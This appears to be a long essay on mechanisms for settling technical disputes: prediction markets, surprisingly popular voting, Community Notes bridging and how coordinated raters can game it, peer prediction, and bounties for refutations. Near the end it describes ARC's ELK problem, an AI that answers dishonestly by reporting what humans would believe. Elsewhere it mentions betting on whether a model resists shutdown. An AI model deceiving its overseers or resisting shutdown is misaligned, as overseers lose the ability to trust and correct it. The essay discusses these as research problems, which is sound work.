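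Forecasters also lacked the most important fact, which was that the result had already been proved. Alpöge's own timeline ends on 16 November with a proof of a more general version, so the result existed for several days while the public forecast was still for the next decade. Someone who knew about the proof could have made a large profit by correcting the price on a real-money market, if their employer allowed it, but one new forecast among many barely moves the median on Metaculus.

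Traders then moved sharply on another problem, whether P equals NP. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who saw the price of a resolution before 2028 go from 5% to over 50% in about a week. The odds went from 1:19 to 1:1. To justify that change, the news from mathematics would have to be about 19 times as likely if somebody is about to settle P versus NP as if nobody is.

Mowshowitz called the move an overreaction, although he thought 5% had been too low. The prices for different dates also seemed inconsistent to him. He considered traders' 16% chance of a verified answer within 37 days too high and the prices for 2029 and later too low. He hadn't known the market existed, which suggests few people had been watching the old price. The problem is still open, so the outcome can't yet show which price was better.

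After Alpöge published, the question changed from when a proof would come to whether this one was correct. A computer check answered that within a day or so, leaving traders little to bet on. A bet is more useful when no machine can yet check an announced proof, as with Deolalikar's 2010 paper on P versus NP. Two days after he sent it out, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson promised to add $200,000 of his own money to the Clay prize if Deolalikar won it.

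Aaronson had not found the error. If he gave the proof a 1% chance of winning, his promise had an expected cost of $2,000, so it was a much more serious statement of doubt than a downvote. Readers could see from it how confident one expert was several days before Immerman and Tao could explain what was wrong.

### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In late 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a prediction about AI progress on which they disagreed. Christiano expected AI to improve quickly but fairly smoothly, so past trends would remain a useful guide. Yudkowsky expected more abrupt jumps.

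Christiano and Yudkowsky bet, for credit rather than money, on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six hard problems for school students. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold.

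Yudkowsky won, but the result is only weak evidence of who was right overall. For someone who had thought the two men equally reliable, and took Christiano's probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%, the gold medal should have moved the odds from 1:1 to 2:1 in Yudkowsky's favour. No gold would have shifted the odds towards Christiano by a factor of only $0.92/0.84\approx1.1$. Both men thought gold unlikely, so the outcome counted against both forecasts, though more against Christiano's.

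The result is even weaker evidence about the argument behind the bet. A Google DeepMind system had missed gold by a single point in 2024, which looks more like fast, steady progress than a jump. Christiano had also put the chance of an AI solving the contest's hardest problem below 4%, and in 2025 both models failed to solve it. Someone could reasonably conclude that progress was as smooth as he expected, but faster.

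Neither man's view of whether advanced AI would kill everyone followed from his number. Settling that question with bets would take many predictions on which the two views clearly disagree. People who accept different arguments often expect the same events for years, which leaves them nothing to bet on.

### Wording, waiting and thin trading

The wording of the Olympiad bet also nearly changed its result. Christiano and Yudkowsky had started from an existing challenge that required an open-source system and proofs that a computer could check. The models that reached gold in 2025 were private and wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical English. Under the challenge's rules, the bet would have resolved "no", even though the models had the ability that interested both men.

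Questions in political markets are also hard to word. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* compared two questions about whether the 2026 US midterm elections would be free and fair. One implied a 59% chance and the other 92%. The terms of the second explicitly allowed observers to note isolated problems without changing the answer, which probably explains much of the gap. A contract on whether an AI is "misaligned" or has "sought power" would be at least as hard to word. If a panel or expert consensus decided the outcome, traders would be predicting an opinion, and the market would be no more reliable than that opinion.

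Distant dates weaken the incentive. Suppose a contract will settle in 20 years, the money staked on it earns nothing, and a trader could earn 5% a year elsewhere. A dollar in 20 years is then worth

$$\frac{1}{1.05^{20}}\approx0.38$$

dollars today. Even someone who is certain that the claim is false won't pay more than 38 cents for "no", so a false claim can stay at 62% with nobody willing to correct it. Paying interest on stakes would remove this problem, though not the risk that the site closes first.

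Thin trading makes prices easy to move. In the worked example, $150 lowered a claim's price from 90% to 20%. This helps a single expert correct a popular error, but a crank could distort a correct price for as little money. Other traders can profit by correcting it if they notice.

A larger subsidy would attract more traders, but somebody has to pay for it. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, explains in an essay quoted by Astral Codex Ten that informed traders can profit only if someone else loses money. The loser could be a badly informed gambler, a sponsor who wants the information, or someone buying insurance. Sponsors are scarce because once one of them has paid the subsidy, everyone can read the price for free.

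### Bets on the end of the world

Better wording can't fix a contract on human extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings if AI killed everyone. A "yes" share is therefore worth nothing to a selfish trader, however likely they think extinction is, while a "no" share pays in every future in which they can spend the money. The price of "yes" should then fall towards zero whatever people believe, so a low price would not be evidence that AI is safe. The same problem applies, less strongly, to any catastrophe that would destroy the exchange or make money useless.

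One way round this is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

Such a bet is hard to read as a probability because it is also a loan. Doubling over 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year. If Caplan could safely earn 2% above inflation elsewhere, his $100 would grow to about $129, so the bet is good for him if he thinks the chance of getting his $200 is above 65%. If he could earn 5.5%, he would have to be certain of getting the $200. The break-even point also depends on whether he trusts Yudkowsky to pay, and someone who wanted cash in 2017 might take Yudkowsky's side without believing in doom.

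### Nearer and conditional questions

Another remedy is to bet on events that would come well before a catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten describes MNX, a new exchange from two people at the prediction site Manifold. One of its contracts depends on the highest score any AI reaches by the end of the year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI models' capabilities. The contract settles on a published number, and soon enough for the winners to collect.

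The founders hope to attract people who want insurance. A company that would suffer from rapid AI progress might buy contracts that pay out if progress is rapid, even at a slightly bad price. These purchases would bring in money without relying on gamblers or sponsors. They could also distort the forecast a little, since a company might pay 35 cents for protection against an event it thinks has a 30% chance of happening.

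A contract on capabilities can test part of a forecast like *AI 2027*, but it doesn't test whether a capable AI would seek power. Traders could get closer to that question by betting on, for example, whether a named evaluator will report that a new model resisted shutdown in a specified test. Someone would still have to argue that behaviour in the test predicts behaviour outside it, and the contract wouldn't pay anyone for getting that argument right.

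Conditional contracts can isolate one step of an argument. A trader could bet that a model will fail an honesty test if its developer uses a certain training method, and get the money back if the developer never uses it. Hanson proved that under the logarithmic rule, such a bet changes the estimated chance of failure given the method without changing the estimated chance that the developer will use it. So people who disagree about timelines could still bet on this step. But the price wouldn't show that the method causes the failure, since developers might choose it mainly for models that were already hard to train.

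Bets could work better on the checkable parts of arguments. Suppose people could have bet on whether an independent review of the *AI 2027* timelines code would find a bug that moved the median date by at least six months. Anyone who found the speed-up bug, which moved it by nine months, could have bought "yes" before publishing. This would have given people a financial reason to read the code even if they expected the forum to dislike what they found. But the sponsor would have had to suspect the code enough to ask the question, and to pay for the review as well as the market.

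Chen and Pennock describe a different approach, peer prediction, for claims that no event or review can settle. It pays people according to how their answers compare with other people's.

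## Counting votes so that a correct minority can win

A site can compare people's answers to set their pay. It can also sometimes use them to tell that a majority is wrong, without an answer key, if it asks one extra question or tracks who usually agrees with whom.

### More popular than predicted

Most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania say yes, probably because they know it as a large, historic city in that state. The capital is Harrisburg, and those who say no probably know that. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses this question to introduce a rule that lets the better-informed minority win.

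Each person answers a yes-or-no question and guesses what percentage of the others will say yes. The rule picks the answer that got a larger share of the votes than people predicted on average. Prelec and colleagues call this the "surprisingly popular" answer.

To see why this works, suppose two thirds of people would answer "yes, Philadelphia is the capital" if it were not, and 20 out of 21 would if it were. Voters know both figures but not which one applies, so their guesses of the "yes" share fall between 67% and 95%. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so the actual share is 67%. Because that is lower than the average guess, "no" wins with a third of the votes.

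The table compares this with a question that the majority gets right, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. The figures come from the model, not from a survey.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average guess of the share who say yes | 81% | 42% |
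| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence but different correct answers, so no method that uses only votes and confidence can get both right.

The same reasoning could help a correct refutation win when few people understand it. In the earlier example, where 15% of voters could follow a correct refutation and surface cues misled most of the others, only 47.5% of voters accepted it. If the refutation had been wrong, 40% of the non-specialists would still have accepted it because of the cues, but only 10% of the specialists would have, so 35.5% of all voters would have accepted it. Voters who knew both totals would guess that the share accepting it was somewhere in between. With 101 voters and an average guess of 41.5%, the correct refutation passes about 90% of the time under the surprisingly popular rule, compared with 31% under a majority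 vote.

### How well the rule did

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items: state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge.

The artworks show how a majority vote can be less accurate than the average voter. Most art is cheap, so someone who doesn't recognise a work sensibly guesses a low price. When a work was worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. Everyone had used the same fact about prices, and the vote counted it once per person. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by accepting a high price when only about 25% of voters chose one.

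These questions gave the rule more room to improve on the majority than ordinary questions might. The capitals test asked about the largest city in each state, which is a natural wrong guess for the capital. The researchers chose the general knowledge questions so that the majority had been wrong on about half of them in a pilot.

### When the rule fails

The surprisingly popular rule can only find the answer that best fits what the voters know, so its answer will be wrong if all the available evidence is misleading.

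The rule also depends on people being able to guess how others will vote. Someone with no idea will probably guess 50%, and if everyone does, the rule gives the same result as a majority vote. This may explain the weak result for general knowledge, where the average guess was between 40% and 60% on 81% of the questions.

A more worrying case for a forum is a mistaken minority that is larger than people think. If 10% of readers believe a crank theory but readers guess, on average, that only 5% do, the theory is surprisingly popular and wins. This can't happen in the model because voters know how many people would believe the theory if it were false, but real readers may not know that.

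Voters can also cheat by entering false guesses. Suppose 48 of 100 voters accept a claim and everyone guesses that 50% will, so the claim loses. If ten of its supporters enter a guess of 0% instead, the average guess falls to 45% and the claim wins.

Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the Bayesian truth serum, a payment rule that Prelec had published in 2004. It pays people for guessing the votes accurately, and it scores each answer by

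$$\ln\frac{\text{actual share of votes}}{\text{predicted share of votes}}.$$

In the Philadelphia example, "no" scores about 0.6 and "yes" about −0.2. People who say yes would still expect to score best by answering honestly, because they think yes votes are common and expect those who disagree to underestimate how common. They therefore expect "yes" to be surprisingly popular.

The payment may not keep voters honest if they care more about the result than the money. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) points out that the original rule assumes people don't vote strategically, and proposes a version meant to keep them honest even when they have their own preferences.

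To use the rule, a forum would have to ask a precise question, such as whether a reply shows that a certain step in a post is wrong, and collect each reader's answer and their guess about how others will answer. It would also have to hide the tally until people had responded. Ordinary votes on LessWrong and the EA Forum provide at most the answer, and the visible score would show readers what they are supposed to guess.

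Ranking a whole thread this way is harder. Ten comments can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and nobody can guess how many people will choose each order. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) proposes simpler questions, such as asking people only which item they think others will put first.

### Bridging between camps

Community Notes, on the social network X, addresses a different problem, that one side can outvote the other. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that a majority rule originally decided which notes the public saw. In March 2022 the site replaced it with "bridging", which favours notes that people with different points of view rate as helpful.

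A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The software predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_uf_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all ratings, $i_u$ is how generous the rater is, and $i_n$ is how helpful the note is. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint $f_u$ by the note's viewpoint $f_n$, so it is positive when the two lean the same way. The software fits all these values together to the full record of ratings, with no viewpoints supplied in advance. In practice, the viewpoint scale mostly follows the left–right political divide.

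As Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gaming Consensus*, scoring a note is like drawing a line through a graph of its ratings, with raters' viewpoints on the horizontal axis. The slope of the line is $f_n$, and its height at viewpoint zero is the helpfulness score $i_n$. If only one camp likes a note, the line is steep and the slope accounts for that camp's support. The site uses $i_n$ as the score because the other terms describe the raters or their sympathy with the note. It displays a note only if $i_n$ is at least 0.40, and it also rejects notes with very steep slopes and runs further checks.

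Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of −0.5 and 10 have a viewpoint of +0.5, and $\mu+i_u$ is 0.3 for all of them. If the software simply fits the best line, $i_n$ is the average of the two camps' approval rates, minus 0.3.

| Note | Approval in the large camp | Approval in the small camp | Overall approval | $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleases the large camp | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.2 |
| Pleases most of both camps | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.5 |
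| Corrects the large camp | 20% | 100% | 28% | 0.3 |

Only the second note appears, although the first has more support. Bridging gives the small camp as much influence as the large one, so the small camp has something close to a veto over notes that the majority likes. But it can't get its own correction displayed, even if the correction is right.

### Few notes appear, and late

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, cite figures showing that the site displayed only 8.3% of the notes written between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. By then, attention to most posts has already peaked.

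Part of the reason is a deliberate penalty that keeps $i_n$ low until a note has many ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that it works as if every note started with about nine ratings that add nothing to its score. If a note's ratings average $\bar r$ after subtracting the other terms in the model, then with $k$ ratings its score is

$$i_n=\bar r\times\frac{k}{k+8.97}.$$

The second note in the table has $\bar r=0.5$, so it needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. With 20 ratings, it would score only 0.35. Laprevotte found 178,783 undisplayed notes with a high enough average but too few ratings. Among those at least 180 days old, 44% had received no ratings from eligible raters after the first day.

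Laprevotte proposes displaying a note once the evidence from its raters is at least as strong, on eight measures, as it was for five notes X has already displayed. In a test on past data, this would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X displayed. Randomly selected raters found the extra notes about as helpful as those that only X's own system chose. But five coordinated accounts could push through 17.7% of the notes they targeted, compared with 4.0% under the present system.

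### Gaming the system

Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, describe how a group could fake agreement. The group's accounts first rate many other notes so that some accounts appear left-leaning and others right-leaning. They then all rate the target note as helpful.

The team estimated from real data that fewer than ten such ratings could lift up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores over the threshold. The figure falls to 7.0% if the accounts are limited to the viewpoints that simulated attackers managed to reach. Ten ratings would cost about $30, mostly for phone plans to verify the accounts. These estimates leave out the site's other safeguards, including checks for accounts that repeatedly vote together.

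X has since added a check that recalculates a note's score using only ratings it requested from contributors. If that score differs too much from the ordinary one, the note doesn't appear. A research forum could borrow this idea without adopting bridging. Asking a random sample of readers to vote would also reduce the problem that only people who care about a thread vote in it.

Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. If a note's supporters are all moderately left-leaning, a "not helpful" rating from someone further left makes the line steeper, which raises its value at viewpoint zero.

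Raters can also keep good notes from being displayed. Truong and colleagues ran the public code on simulated raters and notes whose true helpfulness they knew. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the system failed to display 1.3% of the helpful ones. With a realistic pattern of ratings, in which most people rate few notes, it failed to display more than 40%. The two simulations differed in other ways too, so sparse ratings may not explain the whole gap.

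When about 12% of the simulated raters consistently marked down helpful notes, the system displayed no helpful notes. Its filter ignores people whose ratings often disagree with the final result, but with that many bad raters, their ratings were influencing the result. On a research forum, such a filter could also remove someone who is often right when the majority is wrong.

### Notes written by AI

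Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI systems that write Community Notes, while human raters still decide which notes appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026, one AI writer built by X's own team wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters found helpful enough to display.

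Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher, and raters on the left and right also preferred them on average. But only 13% of the AI notes appeared, compared with 18% of the human notes. The AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes.

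X's AI writer includes a model trained on what people previously found helpful. Its notes should therefore improve in whatever raters reward, whether that is accuracy or polish.

### Whether agreement across camps shows that a claim is correct

Displayed notes seem mostly accurate, at least on some subjects. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate.

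Health notes in general did less well in *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025). The study used AI judges to check whether notes that Community Notes had rated helpful cited relevant sources, represented them correctly, and were helpful. Only 73% passed all three checks. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. Some of the failures could be mistakes by the AI judges, and a note can fail the last check without being false.

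*Fact-check?* (2026) looked at posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to verify. Among posts for which someone had written a critical note, X displayed one on 27.5% of those Grok judged false and 15.5% of those it judged true. The process seems to favour correct notes, but not by much. Grok can be wrong, and more than a third of the notes displayed on "true" posts didn't dispute the main claim.

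Raters on X can also rely on experts. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) notes that the system frequently depends on professional fact-checkers. As on Wikipedia, relying on experts works less well for a new argument, because there may be no reliable source to cite for it.

Agreement across camps on a technical question is good evidence when the camps tend to make different mistakes. Suppose AI sceptics would accept 80% of valid objections to *AI 2027* and 70% of invalid ones. Suppose the forecast's supporters would accept 60% of valid objections and 20% of invalid ones. An upvote from a sceptic then multiplies the odds that an objection is valid by $0.8/0.7\approx1.14$, and one from a supporter multiplies them by 3. If people vote independently, one supporter's upvote is as strong evidence as about eight from sceptics. Lifland's admission that the model had a bug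 was convincing for the same reason, since a supporter of the forecast is unlikely to accept an invalid objection to it.

Agreement between camps is much weaker evidence of correctness when both are likely to miss the same flaw. In the earlier coding example, the insecure answer worked for 90% of readers and the secure one for 70%. Whether an answer worked had nothing to do with readers' politics, so with the same baseline of 0.3, the insecure answer would get an $i_n$ of 0.6 and the secure one 0.4. Bridging would still rank the insecure answer first. Like ordinary voting, it also can't help with objections that nobody has written, a limitation that *Community Notes* (2025) describes as bias due to omission.

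A forum that wanted to try bridging would already have most of the data it needs, because it records who voted for what. It would also need many people who vote on posts from both sides, since otherwise the software couldn't estimate their viewpoints. And it would have to check what the viewpoint scale measured, which could be a taste for long posts instead of a disagreement about AI. The systems that Selvam and colleagues list, at X, Meta, TikTok and Google, are all for fact-checking on large social platforms, so they don't show how bridging would work on a research forum.

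### Paying people by a later forecast

Neither the surprisingly popular rule nor bridging gives anyone a reason to spend a day checking a proof. Peer prediction is meant to provide one without the eventual outcome that a prediction market needs.

The simplest version would pay readers a dollar for giving the same answer as another reader, but this penalizes anyone who reports a mistake that most others missed. A reader who expects 80% of the others to call a flawed proof correct can expect 80 cents for agreeing with them and 20 cents for reporting the mistake.

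*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) offers a better design. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own probability that a claim is true. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few participants receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns money for moving the forecast towards the final one and loses money for moving it away.

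If a participant changes the forecast from $q_{\text{old}}$ to $q_{\text{new}}$ and the final forecast is $r$, the payment is

$$b\left[r\ln\frac{q_{\text{new}}}{q_{\text{old}}}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-q_{\text{new}}}{1-q_{\text{old}}}\right].$$

This is the logarithmic rule for ordinary prediction markets, with the final forecast in place of the outcome. Suppose the forecast for an argument is 90%, a reader finds a gap and lowers it to 20%, and $b$ is $100. The reader earns about $172 if later readers also see the gap and the market closes at 10%, but loses about $97 if they miss it and the market closes at 85%.

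The reader breaks even if the market closes at 58%, so they profit from finding the gap only if enough later readers recognise it. This encourages the reader to explain the gap clearly, but it also rewards a persuasive explanation of a gap that doesn't exist.

### When honesty pays

Participants might also try to mislead the people who come after them. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody expects to gain by lying if everyone else is honest, provided that the final forecaster can draw on at least $k$ further independent pieces of evidence. With enough new evidence, one person's lie has little effect on the final forecast. The condition is

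$$k>\frac{1}{-\ln(1-\delta)}\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}-\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)}{8\big(\tau\,\eta(1-\eta)\big)^2}\right).$$

Here $\delta$ is a lower bound on how informative each person's evidence is, $\eta$ is the lowest probability of any piece of evidence a person might see, and $\tau$ is the smallest difference in strength between two such pieces.

If each reader concludes only that the claim is true or false and is right 60% of the time, then $\delta\approx0.02$, $\eta=0.4$ and $\tau\approx0.81$, which gives $k=6$. But evidence often comes in finer degrees, and a reader may be tempted to exaggerate slightly. With $\delta=0.02$, $\eta=0.1$ and $\tau=0.1$, the formula requires 511 further readers, more than most technical threads are likely to attract. That number is enough to guarantee honesty, but the formula doesn't show that it is necessary,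 so fewer readers might do in practice.

The proof also assumes that participants start from the same beliefs, update them rationally and have evidence that is independent given the truth. The last assumption is doubtful on a forum whose regulars have read the same posts. If they share a misconception, the final forecast will contain it, and the market will pay people for agreeing with it.

### Answers that contain no information

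Participants could also ignore the question and all give the same number. Peer prediction has long had this problem, since a rule that rewards matching answers may pay people who agree to say "yes" to everything. In Srinivasan and colleagues' design, someone who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing from the scoring rule, because $\ln 1=0$, so honest forecasting should pay better.

This doesn't rule out collusion. If the market opens at 50%, one member of a group could move it to 99% and the others could leave it there. The first member would earn about $64, which the group could share. An honest outsider who corrected the forecast would lose money if the group moved it back before the market closed. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several final forecasts, which would help against a few careless participants but not against a group that made most of those forecasts. They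 also mention that a site could have people it trusts make the final forecasts. That would be safer, though the other participants would then be predicting what those people think.

A forum would need to collect one probability from each reader in turn on a precisely worded claim. It would also need money or points for the payments and a way to stop people from using several accounts. To score 20 participants on average with $k=6$, it would close the market with a probability of 1 in 26 after each forecast and pay the last six a flat fee.

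Srinivasan and colleagues prove results about this design but don't test it on people, and they call such tests the most important next step. They describe the evidence on earlier peer prediction methods as limited and mixed, with results that depend on details such as how much effort the task takes. Checking a technical argument takes a lot of effort, so a trial on easy questions wouldn't show whether the payments were large enough to get people to check one.

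## Prizes, bounties and structured disputes that pay for refutations

Other schemes reward people with money or recognition for finding mistakes, without using forecasts. Someone who refutes a technical claim usually gets little of either reward. The work can take an expert weeks, it may offend people who later review that expert's papers, and it rarely counts for as much as a new result. University of Bern's *ERROR*, the web page of a project that pays for such checks, says that both the critic and the criticised have "little to gain and much to lose" from error detection.

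Some refutations therefore never become papers. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a new algorithm for training neural networks whose inventors had compared it with a badly tuned version of the standard one. The researcher who noticed this said the field wouldn't value a paper about it, and documented it only on Twitter.

### A conference track for refutations

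Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at large conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Unlike journals, these have no editors who can later retract a paper or attach a correction. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, and reviewers had only a few weeks to read them. Critics can submit a refutation as an ordinary paper, but Schaeffer and colleagues say reviewers are often indifferent to the criticised work, and a few are connected with its authors.

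One proposal is a separate "Refutations and Critiques" track at the main conferences. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous, constructive and about a central claim, and how influential the original paper is. The original authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the paper so that readers who find one also find the other.

A critique could qualify for payment by showing that a result depends on an unrealistic assumption, even if the result reproduces. For example, several papers predicted that AI models would quickly get worse as they trained on text written by earlier models. The calculations were correct, but the papers assumed that each new model would learn only from the output of the latest one, which nobody expects to happen. When critics mixed in real data, they saw little or no decline.

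### The case against min-p

*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025), a sample submission, re-examined a paper from ICLR 2025. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and a sampler determines which tokens the model may pick. The established top-p method keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total. Min-p drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. If that fraction is 0.1 and the top token has a probability of 60%, min-p drops every token below 6%.

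The paper that introduced min-p claimed that the method made text both better and more varied. ICLR's reviewers gave the paper the 18th-highest score of all submissions, and the conference selected it for a talk.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the inventors of min-p had left out a third of the scores from their human evaluation. All the omitted scores were for a second rival method, basic sampling. The inventors had also pooled every setting into one statistical test. Such a test can show that min-p scored higher on average, but not that it scored higher "across all settings", as they had claimed.

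The critics ran 12 tests on the settings meant to produce varied text. Min-p was significantly better in five at the 5% level. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, it was significantly better in only one.

That refutes the claim that min-p is better "across all settings", but not the weaker claim that it is slightly better on average. Min-p had the higher average score in all 12 comparisons, and if it were no better than its rivals, we would expect fewer than one of the 12 tests to reach the 5% level by chance. The tests aren't independent, because the same people rated all the samplers. Still, a nonsignificant result doesn't show that two methods are equal.

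The critics' other arguments are stronger. The inventors ran a second human evaluation in response to the criticism. Min-p came out ahead only at settings where every sampler performed below its best, so someone who just wants the best text would gain nothing from using it.

The inventors had also tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p when an AI model judged the output, and about ten times as many as for basic sampling. The best of many tries tends to beat the best of a few. If the samplers were identical and their scores differed only by luck, the best of $2n$ tries would beat the best of $n$ with probability

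$$\frac{2n}{2n+n}=\frac23,$$

and the best of $10n$ would do so about 91% of the time. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave min-p, top-p and a third method equal numbers of settings on a set of school mathematics problems, they could hardly tell them apart.

The inventors replied that the critics had used a prompt format meant for only one family of models. The critics reran the tests and got nearly the same result, although min-p now did better on two of 12 models. The inventors added the missing scores to their paper and withdrew a claim that 49,000 software repositories used min-p. The critics say the inventors left their conclusions from the human evaluation unchanged.

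The critics' tests took about 6,000 hours on high-end AI chips. Few people would spend that much on a comment under a paper.

### Objections, and what NeurIPS did

Schaeffer and colleagues consider the objection that important refutations already get into the main conferences. Some do, but researchers may give up on others or post them where few people look. *Distill*, a respected online journal, published a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a neural network), and the critique has about 2% as many citations as the original.

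A refutation can also be wrong. The critics of one defence against adversarial examples reported that it didn't work, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest strict review and several rounds of exchange with the original authors. But they argue that reviewers are too few and too rushed to catch errors in ordinary papers, and the new track would draw on the same reviewers. Review in the new track could still work better, because checking whether someone left out a third of the data is easier than searching a whole paper for an unknown mistake.

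NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 position-paper track but has adopted only part of it. NeurIPS is trying out an official reproducibility track at its 2026 meeting, according to its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*. The journal *TMLR* must accept a paper before it can enter the track, and the papers don't appear in the NeurIPS proceedings.

The track accepts studies of whether claims published since 2025 hold up or generalise, including studies that confirm them. The reanalysis of min-p would probably qualify, but a purely theoretical objection might not. A refutation of an older paper wouldn't qualify, even if people still rely on that paper.

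### ERROR

The ERROR project at the University of Bern, which started in February 2024, pays reviewers to look for mistakes in influential psychology papers. It copies the "bug bounties" that software companies pay for reports of security flaws. According to Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, a reviewer gets up to 1,000 Swiss francs per paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that depends on how severe the errors are. The paper's authors get 250 francs for supplying their data and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

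The fixed fee matters because most checks won't find anything dramatic. A reviewer who sees a 10% chance of a 2,500-franc bonus can expect an average of 250 francs from it, which is poor pay for days of work. A report with no findings is also useful, since readers then know that someone looked.

The bonus gives reviewers a reason to exaggerate errors, and the authors' extra 250 francs gives them a reason to play errors down. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, an ERROR supervisor assesses the reviewer's report and sends it to the authors for a reply. The project then recommends anything from a small correction to a retraction, and the journal decides whether to act on it.

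Russell Poldrack, a neuroscientist at Stanford, did ERROR's first review. He examined a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel, a former college classmate of ERROR's founder, Malte Elson. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reports that Poldrack checked a tenth of the studies Wessel had surveyed and found minor errors, none of which affected the results. Wessel then had his trainees recheck every study, and they found more mistakes but also made some new ones. The journal's editor decided no correction was necessary.

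Another review, announced in January 2025, had a bigger effect. ERROR (2025) found a major error in a paper by Eric Hehman and colleagues on racial bias and lethal force by police. The error affected a core conclusion, and the project recommended that the authors seek a correction. Other researchers praised Hehman for discussing the finding openly.

ERROR needs the authors' consent to check a paper, partly because only they can supply the data and code. By August 2024, only 17 of the 134 authors it had selected had agreed. Authors who suspect a problem in their own paper can choose not to reply, so the papers ERROR checks are probably sounder than average.

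ERROR also works slowly. It planned to review 100 papers in four years, but Elson counted only four finished reviews in *The ERROR project*, a July 2025 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. One of the four found a major error, but with so few papers, the true rate of major errors could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%.

The budget of 250,000 francs allows 2,500 francs per planned paper, covering all costs. In *ERЯOR*, the project's newer name, Elson, Hussey and colleagues say they want to find out whether this kind of checking is worth its cost, counting the grants funders would otherwise spend on research that builds on flawed work.

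### A prize that a counterexample could defeat

An essay about AI risk has no data or code to request, so contests on the subject have had to judge entries in other ways. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group founded by Paul Christiano, offered $5,000 to $50,000 for ideas on "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the goal as getting an AI model to answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the answer.

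ARC's main example was an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. If a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of a camera, the AI could detect that the diamond was gone even though the people watching the screen could not. Training the AI to answer "Is the diamond still there?" is hard because people can mark its answers only in cases they understand. In those cases, an AI that reports what a human viewer would believe gets the same marks as one that reports what it has detected.

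Entrants proposed training methods, and ARC looked for a counterexample, meaning a conceivable AI that would do well under the method and still learn to answer dishonestly. One idea is to favour simple models, because reporting the truth should be simpler than imitating a person. The counterexample is an AI whose internal picture of the world is so unlike ours that translating it into our terms would be more complicated than predicting what a person would think.

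ARC's staff judged the entries, but this standard gave them less freedom than most judges have because they had to describe a specific failure that anyone could then examine. People could still disagree about whether a particular AI was plausible, or whether an old counterexample covered a new proposal. One entrant posted two proposals in the LessWrong discussion of *Prizes for ELK proposals* because he wanted to know why ARC thought its existing counterexamples already covered them.

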